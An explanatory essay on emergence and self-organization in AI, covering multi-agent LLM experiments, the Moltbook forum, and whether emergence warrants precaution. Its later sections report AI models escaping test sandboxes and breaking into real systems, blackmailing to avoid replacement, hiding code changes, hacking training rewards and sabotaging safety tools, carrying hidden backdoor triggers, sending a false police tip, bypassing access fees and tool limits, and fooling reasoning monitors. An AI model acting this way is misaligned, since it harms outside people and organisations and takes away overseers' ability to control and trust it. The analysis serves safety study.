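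A hierarchy formed, and it shifted as the task changed from pushing the box in a straight line to turning it. Some teams had one dominant agent throughout, while in others dominance alternated between agents, depending on the random weights at the start of training. The reward set the team's goal, but nobody had assigned a leader. The members of a group can therefore self-organize how they divide the work even when their goal is controlled from outside.

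### Agreeing on a name

In a group of language-model agents, each model's weights are fixed, but the pattern of choices across the group can become organized. The boundary is also easier to draw, because the agents are separate programs that interact by rules the researchers set in advance.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether a group of large language model (LLM) agents can settle on a shared name. Each population had 24 agents running the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as the name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention the wider population.

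This experiment is about as good a case of self-organization as an ant trail. With all four models tested, the agents began with random choices and ended up all using the same letter. Three of the models reached agreement in about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents also agreed. Order increased without anyone telling the agents which letter to use. The populations could also reorganize. When the researchers added agents that always used a different letter, the rest switched once the added agents made up a large enough share of the population. That share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

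Although the letters were interchangeable, some won more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is not a significant preference. By the third move, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. The increase came from how the agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

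Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias in agents that have no bias individually. Agents with an empty memory are individually unbiased, but a single agent shows the bias in how it responds to certain histories, which is how the researchers could trace it. Testing one agent on many invented histories could have revealed the bias without a population, though someone would have had to think of the right histories.

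### Did the models already know the game?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections. First, after a successful match, the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the name that just matched, which by itself makes further matches on that name more likely. Second, the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognized the setup. Most identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice is best. Fewer predicted that the whole game would converge.

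Flint Ashery and colleagues argued in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agreement between pairs does not guarantee agreement in a population. If every pair stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would stick to different names. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered that they had one opponent.

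If each agent expected the whole population to agree and worked towards that, it would hold a model of the global result, like the robots that all store the drawing of a ring. Under De Wolf and Holvoet's definitions, this would be self-organization without emergence. The reply makes this less likely, but both sides rely on models' reports about themselves, which are weak evidence of what determines their choices. The bias towards M is better evidence, because neither knowing that such games converge nor a rule that treats all names alike would favour M over Q.

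Knowledge from training data would not rule out self-organization. Ants evolved their response to pheromone, and their trails are still self-organized. The test is whether something outside the group imposed the pattern, and these populations received no instruction about which letter to choose.

### A group that remembers

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents a choice between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others currently thought and stated its own opinion. It had no memory of earlier steps. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that it chose opinion A closely followed one formula:

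*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*)))

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B, *β* is how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* is the model's bias toward A or B. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

Suppose the model has no preference, so *h* is 0, and 60 per cent of the agents hold A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0.5, the next agent has a 55 per cent chance of choosing A, and the majority tends to shrink. If *β* is 2, the chance is 69 per cent, and the majority tends to grow. The switch occurs at *β* = 1. This is emergence by Steinhardt's definition, because a steady increase in *β* turns a group that stays divided into one that favours one option. The same formula describes magnets, where *β* corresponds to the inverse of temperature.

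A group can also retain the effect of an event that its members do not remember. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. The ordinary agents had switched opinions and did not switch back, although none of them could remember the removed agents. The effect was preserved only in the current distribution of opinions, which each agent read and helped to maintain. With a different pair of opinions, even 225 fixed-opinion agents had no lasting effect.

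These groups are less clearly decentralised than the ones that agreed on a letter, because the researchers' program gives each agent a summary of everyone's opinion. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that people commonly call such cases emergent, but say that researchers cannot use them as a strict test of whether global order comes from purely local incentives.

### Coordination without conversation

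Groups of agents often outperform a single agent, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers tend to explain this by saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The paper describes an experiment by Christoph Riedl as an example of a proper test. The experiment looks for information that the agents carry only jointly, just as two coin tosses together show whether they match, although neither toss alone gives any information about that.

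In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently.

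Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions and 200 in which each agent also received a personality. In another 200, the agents had personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the measures was

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X* now; *V* next)

where *V* is the group's error, *X* is one agent's guess, the sum runs over all agents, and *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *S* is positive if the group's current error says more about its next error than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. For comparison, Riedl scrambled the data in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other shifted the agents' guesses in time so that they no longer lined up.

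About 3.5 per cent of the groups differed significantly from the scrambled data at the usual 5 per cent level. Chance alone should produce about that many, so no single group's result is convincing. But combining all the groups gave a very strong result under each set of instructions.

The instruction to think about others changed how the groups coordinated. After correction for bias and trends over time, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in the groups given that instruction. A third agent's guesses added almost nothing to those of the best pair, though, so the agents were mostly aligning with one another in pairs. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three kinds of group. Joint information and overlapping information predicted success only in combination.

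Whether these groups organize themselves depends on whether their instructions count as external control. Riedl's summary is that prompts can "steer" a collection of agents into a collective, which sounds like external control. But the agents received their prompts before the game began, and the definition by Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues excludes only explicit external commands during execution. De Wolf and Holvoet set no such limit, so by their definition the prompts could still count as control. The feedback during the game resembles a training loss, since it measures how well the whole group is doing without indicating which agents should change. But each agent works out its own response, whereas a training program calculates the change for every weight.

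### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to offer a test outside the laboratory. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), more than two million agents registered. They posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this for spontaneous behaviour.

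In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish what the agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give just over 1. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six widely reported phenomena, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

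The labels for individual agents are not very reliable. They had no significant relation to promotional content or to features of the owners' accounts, so Li relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown that forced agents to log in again. But the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. In one, it was the human-operated agents, because the others had to wait for their owners to notice. In the other, the scheduled agents resumed before people did. The general warning is better supported, because an investigation had found that people could post directly as any agent.

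A regular posting schedule does not show that an agent acts independently. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Form Without Function* (2026) used changes in the instructions to separate their effects from those of the underlying models. Posting volume, spam and upvoting shifted when the instructions did, and firm limits changed behaviour overnight. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that they came from the models. Neither source of behaviour involves the agents influencing one another.

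Self-organization depends on interaction, and there was little of it among the agents. Li found that agents returned each other's comments in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports more social influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. The norms are the most interesting result because a shared model would not explain why agents behaved differently in different communities. To show self-organization, researchers would still have to rule out that owners or community instructions had set the norms.

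### Emergent agency

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "emergent agency" for capabilities or goals that a group has and its members lack. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, although a single termite cannot. Similarly, if one AI system planned research, another predicted the properties of molecules and a third synthesized chemicals, together they could design new compounds that none could design alone. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, though simple termite-inspired robots had built large structures without central coordination.

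A fair test of a group's capability has to distinguish emergent behaviour from mere accumulation. Suppose one agent solves a tenth of a set of puzzles. If ten such agents work separately and their attempts are independent, at least one will solve any given puzzle about 65 per cent of the time. A group of ten that solves 60 per cent has therefore not shown a new capability, provided that correct answers are easy to recognize. The test would also need to compare the group with separate agents that have the same tools and total computing power, and with a single agent that has all of those resources. Riedl's experiment did not compare groups with single agents, so it is evidence of coordination but not of a new capability.

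Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict what the system will do. Attributing a goal is especially useful when something blocks the system's usual route. If we know that a colony is building a mound, we can predict that it will repair a hole wherever we make one. A group of AI agents would show an emergent goal if it kept finding new ways to reach the same result, even though nobody had given any member that goal.

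None of the experiments passes this test. A population that returns to its preferred letter may look as if it is pursuing something, as may a magnet that keeps its direction. De Marzo and colleagues could use *β* and *h* alone to predict when groups would change sides, and assuming that the group wants anything would not improve the prediction.

Solé and colleagues set a higher standard, defining agency by how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist as an organized whole. Current AI systems score low because people can copy, pause and restart them no matter what the systems do. Hammond and colleagues consider a case that might score higher, in which agents come to rely on one another so heavily that self-preservation becomes a goal of the group. Researchers could look for this by removing an agent and checking whether the others replace or restore it without being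 told to.

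## Does emergence give good grounds for worry about unintended consequences?

The Stanford report connected emergence with anxiety about unanticipated consequences, and Steinhardt wrote that emergence predicts a "weird and, unfortunately, risk-laden future". Neither set out the reasoning step by step. Some steps depend on emergence, in one sense or another, and others need separate evidence.

### The argument in steps

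A version that both could probably accept goes like this:

1. An AI system does some things that nobody specified.
2. Its developers can't work out from the design what all of these things are, so they have to run the system and look.
3. Their tests cover a small part of the situations the system will meet, and results from today's system may not hold for a larger one.
4. The system may therefore do something in use that its developers did not foresee.
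5. Some unforeseen behaviour could cause serious harm before anyone can stop it.
6. People who build a system that could cause such harm should take precautions, as long as these cost much less than the harm.
7. So precaution is warranted.

The opening claim is the Stanford definition of emergence. Engineers can check an ordinary program against its specification. If a payroll program should deduct 20 per cent tax but deducts 25, anyone with the specification can see the fault. When GPT-3 turned out to be able to add three-digit numbers, there was no specification for how accurately it should do so or what it should do with sums too hard for it.

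Bedau's weak emergence supports the claim that developers have to run the system to find out what it will do. If no shortcut exists, they would have to run it even if they understood the weights perfectly. Each run gives the result for only one starting point. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible prompts of 20 words. Almost all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

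Steinhardt's definition explains why old tests may mislead. He estimated that new capabilities take between six months and five years to go from barely present to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. The dispute over whether jumps in test scores are real matters less here because harm is often all-or-nothing. A break-in that takes 20 steps fails if any step fails, just as an answer on some tests counts only if every symbol is right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of break-ins it completes rises from about 1 to 36 per cent. The victims would experience a sudden change, though someone who had measured the individual steps could have predicted it.

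Self-organization makes a system harder to correct because no single part controls it. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, removing the agents that had swayed a group did not undo their effect. This concern applies to groups, whereas a company can switch off a single model with fixed weights that runs on its own computers.

The argument for worry is weaker when "emergence" means that an effective theory describes the system. A developer who knows the right summary variables, such as the two in De Marzo and colleagues' formula, doesn't have to run the system and wait to see what happens. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to tip a group of agents, so it reduces surprise more reliably than it reduces misuse.

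| Concept | What it adds to the worry | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour nobody specified | There is no specification to check against | Write down limits, then test for violations |
| Qualitative change as a quantity varies | Tests on a smaller system may mislead | Test again at each increase |
| Weak emergence, according to Bedau | No calculation can replace a run | Run the system where it can do no harm |
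| Self-organization | No single part controls the rest | Monitor the whole group and limit what it can reach |
| Effective theory | It reduces the worry | Find the summary variables and track them |

None of these concepts supports the claim that unforeseen behaviour could cause serious harm. A spam filter and an AI agent with a web browser can both behave in ways nobody specified, but the filter can only put an email in the wrong folder. The damage a system can do depends on its abilities and on what people have connected it to.

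### Surprise and harm in the definition

Some engineers treat danger as part of what "emergence" means, which would shorten the argument for worry. Timothy Ferris, a systems engineer at Cranfield University, reports that colleagues use the word for nasty surprises, or at least for outcomes they did not expect. He rejects both usages in *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge* (2017).

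He objects that a definition based on surprise has a "creeping boundary". Suppose a team builds a system and calls one of its unexpected properties emergent. If they then build a second, identical system, they should expect the property, so by the same definition it is no longer emergent, even though nothing about the system has changed. In a 2013 talk, *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby described the same pattern, saying that qualities are emergent until someone learns to explain them. He asked whether failures in complex systems are emergent or just unexpected and answered "Probably the latter", though he thought it might still be useful to treat some of them as a different kind of failure.

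Ferris also objects that harm is a value judgement, and people can disagree about it while agreeing on all the facts. A model that finds a way into a server is useful to an owner who asked for a security check and harmful to one who did not. The skill is the same in both cases, so it can't be emergent in only one of them.

Ferris's own definition covers any characteristic that arises from assembling a system's elements and that no element has alone, such as a bridge's ability to carry traffic. This is nominal emergence. The definition fixes what counts as emergent and doesn't imply that it is good or bad, but it gives no reason for worry. As Ferris points out, producing such characteristics is the purpose of all engineering.

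These objections work against anyone who infers danger from the label "emergent". They are weaker against the step-by-step argument, which needs only the claim that developers did not foresee something. What people foresee changes as they learn, and it should when the question is who is responsible. Ferris himself notes that this could matter in law if a developer allowed an undesirable outcome that followed a pattern already seen. Calling an outcome "unanticipated" therefore requires saying who did not anticipate it and when, but "emergent" is a more useful term if it does not depend on those details.

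Ferris also gives some support to the claim that tests cover too little. Testing a whole system is expensive, so standards prescribe a few distinct scenarios, as with crash tests for cars. Engineers explore slightly different conditions only in simulations, which contain only the effects that someone thought to include.

### Failures of designed systems

Another objection is that designed systems also fail in ways nobody foresaw, so emergence may have little to do with the problem. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its software, written entirely by programmers and reused from an earlier rocket, tried to store a number in too few bits.

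Having a specification makes a difference mainly after a failure. It doesn't prevent accidents, but it makes them easier to diagnose. Investigators traced the loss of the rocket to a particular conversion in the code, which programmers could then correct. The engineer in Ronald and Sipper's story about the face scanner could only train the network again.

Systems built from designed parts can also behave in unwanted ways. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul argued that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. Mogul called for research into its causes and for better tools to anticipate, detect and repair it.

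A known problem with early Ethernet networks, in which several computers shared one cable, shows what such misbehaviour can look like. If two computers transmitted at the same moment, their messages collided, and each computer waited a random number of time slots before trying again. After a message's first collision, the computer waited 0 or 1 slots. After the second it waited between 0 and 3, after the third between 0 and 7, and so on. When the message got through, the computer went back to the shortest range for its next one.

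Suppose computers A and B both have a lot to send, and A gets through first. A's next message collides with the one B is still trying to send. A now chooses a wait of 0 or 1, while B chooses one from 0 to 3. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A goes first in five, B goes first in one, and they collide again in two. If A goes first again, B's range grows to 0 to 7 for the next collision. Then A goes first in 13 of 16 combinations, and B still goes first in only one. Both computers follow the same rule, yet one can keep the other off the cable for a long time.

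This behaviour is unintended, and it is emergent in the sense that no single computer's rule contains it. It isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since the calculation takes only a few lines once somebody thinks of doing it. Such cases show that interactions can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but they provide little evidence about serious harm. Rushby notes that most of Mogul's examples concern slow or unfair service in operating systems and networks, not outright failure.

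Much undesigned behaviour is also useful. Few-shot learning and translation made large language models worth building, and nobody specified either in detail. A rule that treated all undesigned behaviour as a defect would forbid the technology's main benefits along with its risks. This is a strong objection to banning such behaviour, but a much weaker objection to testing for it.

### A rule for testing

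Ronald and Sipper proposed such a rule, under which companies would use their emergence test when reviewing a product's risks before launch. A product built by classical methods would need only minimal testing. If it contained any technology that the test classed as emergent, this would "trigger a stringent review of the testing process" before anyone approved it for production. They reasoned that engineers know the limits of the theories behind classical methods, and so know where a design can be trusted. A trained network has no such known limits. They mention the handwriting recognizer in Apple's Newton handheld computer, whose mistakes a newspaper cartoon made famous. In some applications, they expect the review would save lives.

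They also distinguish surprise that makes the engineer's work frustrating from surprise that makes the finished product unreliable. An evolutionary program that packs boxes onto a pallet may need many attempts and a lot of adjustment, but anyone can look at the result and see whether the boxes fit. A program that shares traffic among web servers may be easy to build and work well for months, then fail under very heavy load. Only the second program needs the stricter review. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is like the packed pallet, because a computer could check it even though nobody had designed the process that produced it.

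The emergence test has two weaknesses as a trigger for review, though. It includes all neural networks that classify inputs, so a toy would need the same review as a car's brakes. Its result also depends on surprise, so the review could become less strict as engineers got used to a kind of network, even though the product had become no safer. This is a practical consequence of Ferris's creeping boundary. A better trigger would depend on both how much harm a failure could do and how well anyone can explain the system's behaviour.

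The rule also depends on testing itself being safe. In 2026, while developers were testing their AI systems, the systems caused several of the incidents that people had worried about.

### What Steinhardt expected

Steinhardt made two fairly definite forecasts in October 2021. He wrote that capabilities such as hacking could appear quite suddenly and enable new forms of misuse "without sufficient time to respond". He also expected deceptive behaviour to emerge as systems became better at planning and more aware of their surroundings. He thought that training on human ratings would encourage deception and that greater ability would make it more feasible.

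The forecast about hacking has held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. This is the kind of misuse he predicted. His forecast did not cover an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no criminal had asked them to.

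Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems. A fourth turned up in August. In all four, Anthropic had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves retrieving a secret piece of data from a target machine. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the connection was open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

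In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the connection was open on purpose. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth, compared with a handful of Anthropic's 141,006 runs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger set covers many models and tasks, but they show that a total over all tests can hide a high rate in one setting.

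These attacks show that people can foresee a kind of behaviour without foreseeing the circumstances in which it will occur. Steinhardt had named hacking almost five years earlier, and Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in the documents it publishes with its models. Yet the company wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

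The developers were also looking for the hacking skill, but they did not intend it to be used against outsiders. Harmful behaviour has not simply increased with each new model. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

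The record on deception is more mixed. Deceptive behaviour did appear, as Steinhardt expected. In staged tests, models from several companies threatened to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* gives a rate of up to 96 per cent. Anthropic has also described test cases in which agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript.

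The causes of the blackmail fit his account less well. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If Anthropic is right about the origin, the models had learned a role from their data, and better planning may have mattered less. A smaller episode is closer to his mechanism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, a model in training began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

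In the four real break-ins, Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions, but it kept stating that its surroundings were simulated when there was good evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first took these statements to be what the model believed, and later wrote that it should not have relied on them so heavily. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. It is unclear whether to call this deception or biased reasoning, and Anthropic considers its evidence from the model's internals weak.

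Steinhardt's success is awkward for his argument, because he could not have foreseen new behaviour if emergence made that impossible. He listed likely kinds of behaviour and gave reasons for expecting them, which was enough to begin preparing. The institutions' slow response, which he also predicted, may have mattered more than any lack of warning.

### Emergent misalignment

The strongest case for real surprise is an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper Jan Betley and colleagues published in February 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of further training on a narrow task, using 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples expressed an opinion about people or AI.

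The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and sometimes gave dangerous advice to people who were merely bored. A second model graded each answer. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful or anti-human aims. The rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

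The controls are the most informative part:

- **Secure code.** A model that had trained on 6,000 examples of safe code gave no misaligned answers, so further training on code was not the cause.
- **The same flawed code, requested openly.** In this version, the user explains that the insecure code is for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Almost all of the misalignment disappeared, although the code itself was the same.
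- **Compliance with harmful requests.** A model trained to accept such requests did so much more often than the insecure-code model, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The effect is therefore different from a general loss of restraint.
- **A hidden trigger.** Another model learned to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and almost never without it. A developer who tested it without the marker would have found nothing wrong.

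The second control suggests that the model had learned something about the assistant in the examples, who deceives an unsuspecting user. Later work supports this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that was associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening this pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them. The pattern's strength also helped predict whether a model would turn out misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

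*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and text about dangerous sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. The effect appeared even in models with only half a billion weights. It also set in quickly during training, which the paper compares to a phase transition.

The effect fits some definitions of emergence and not others. Nobody designed it, since nothing in the narrow training rewarded hostility to humans. Its rapid onset during training fits Steinhardt's definition, in which the quantity that increases can be the length of training. The effect does not fit the scale-based usage well, because very small models show it too. The pattern the OpenAI team found is a good candidate for a summary variable, since researchers can use it to predict and change the behaviour without following every weight.

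Emergent misalignment was unintended and, at the time, unanticipated. Betley and colleagues came across it while studying something else, and in a survey they ran before publication, other researchers rated several of the results as highly unexpected. Developers now know about the risk and can test for it. The effective theory followed within months of the discovery, which is encouraging, but nobody could have tracked the pattern before knowing to look for it.

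Flawed training can have similar effects without anyone choosing harmful examples. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an experiment, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat at them. The model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the other behaviours. This result matches the control in which users openly asked for flawed code.

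In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger version. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations run by another language model, the trained model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly. Because the actions were simulated, the experiment shows that the model was willing to take them, but not how often they would succeed.

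The designers of these tasks made an ordinary engineering mistake. They wanted correct solutions but wrote scoring rules that rewarded something else. In a review that spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training tasks for this and other problems. Some of the broad, undesigned misbehaviour thus begins with a design mistake in the training tasks. As a precaution, developers can check the tasks for such mistakes without a theory of emergence.

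### The October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less dramatic events, in four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the events involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

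The best-known case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model submitted, in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

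The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had therefore anticipated that the model might do something unwelcome on a real website, but not this. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company, then, neither intended the false tip nor anticipated its details, and the tip was emergent only in the sense that nobody had written it. An ordinary gap in the rules explains most of what went wrong. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

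The other categories look more alike. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a script on the server that returned any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there and ran commands on the server. In another, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

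The company knew about this persistence before October. In August it had warned outside testers that agents often look for other routes when a task has no solution, and that security tests push them towards this kind of creativity. Developers also want some persistence, since an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be useless. But they did not intend the model to try to get past barriers that belonged to other people, as it did.

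| Event | Unintended? | Unanticipated? | Undesigned? | Change in kind as a quantity varies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad effects of training on insecure code | Yes | Yes in early 2025, not now | Yes | Yes, with length of training |
| Attacks on real systems during security tests | The targets were, the skill was not | The circumstances were, the kind was not | Yes | Not shown |
| False tip to the police | Yes | In its details | Yes | Not shown |
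| Getting around tokens, fees and tool limits | Yes | The instances were, the tendency was not | Yes | Not shown |

Nobody designed any of the four events to happen, so the Stanford sense of "emergent" does not distinguish the surprising ones from the expected ones. Only the insecure-code experiment has measurements that fit Steinhardt's sense. Self-organization is not needed to explain the break-ins or the October cases. Each of the four break-ins that Anthropic reviewed in September involved a single copy of Claude, with no sign of coordination.

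This evidence requires some caution. Ferris warns that people study cases because something striking happened, and that investigators see only what participants make available. Most information about these events comes from the company whose models caused them. The police statement and AISI's findings are partial exceptions, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the break-ins independently. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the October disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

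Detection was a separate problem from prediction. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the model. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them, too, to treat the surroundings as simulated. A newer system that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

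After the October findings, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked. The cutoff would have stopped the false tip, although nobody had predicted that a model would send one. It would not have stopped the query to the state agency's database, which Claude made while helping a researcher with a statistics project.
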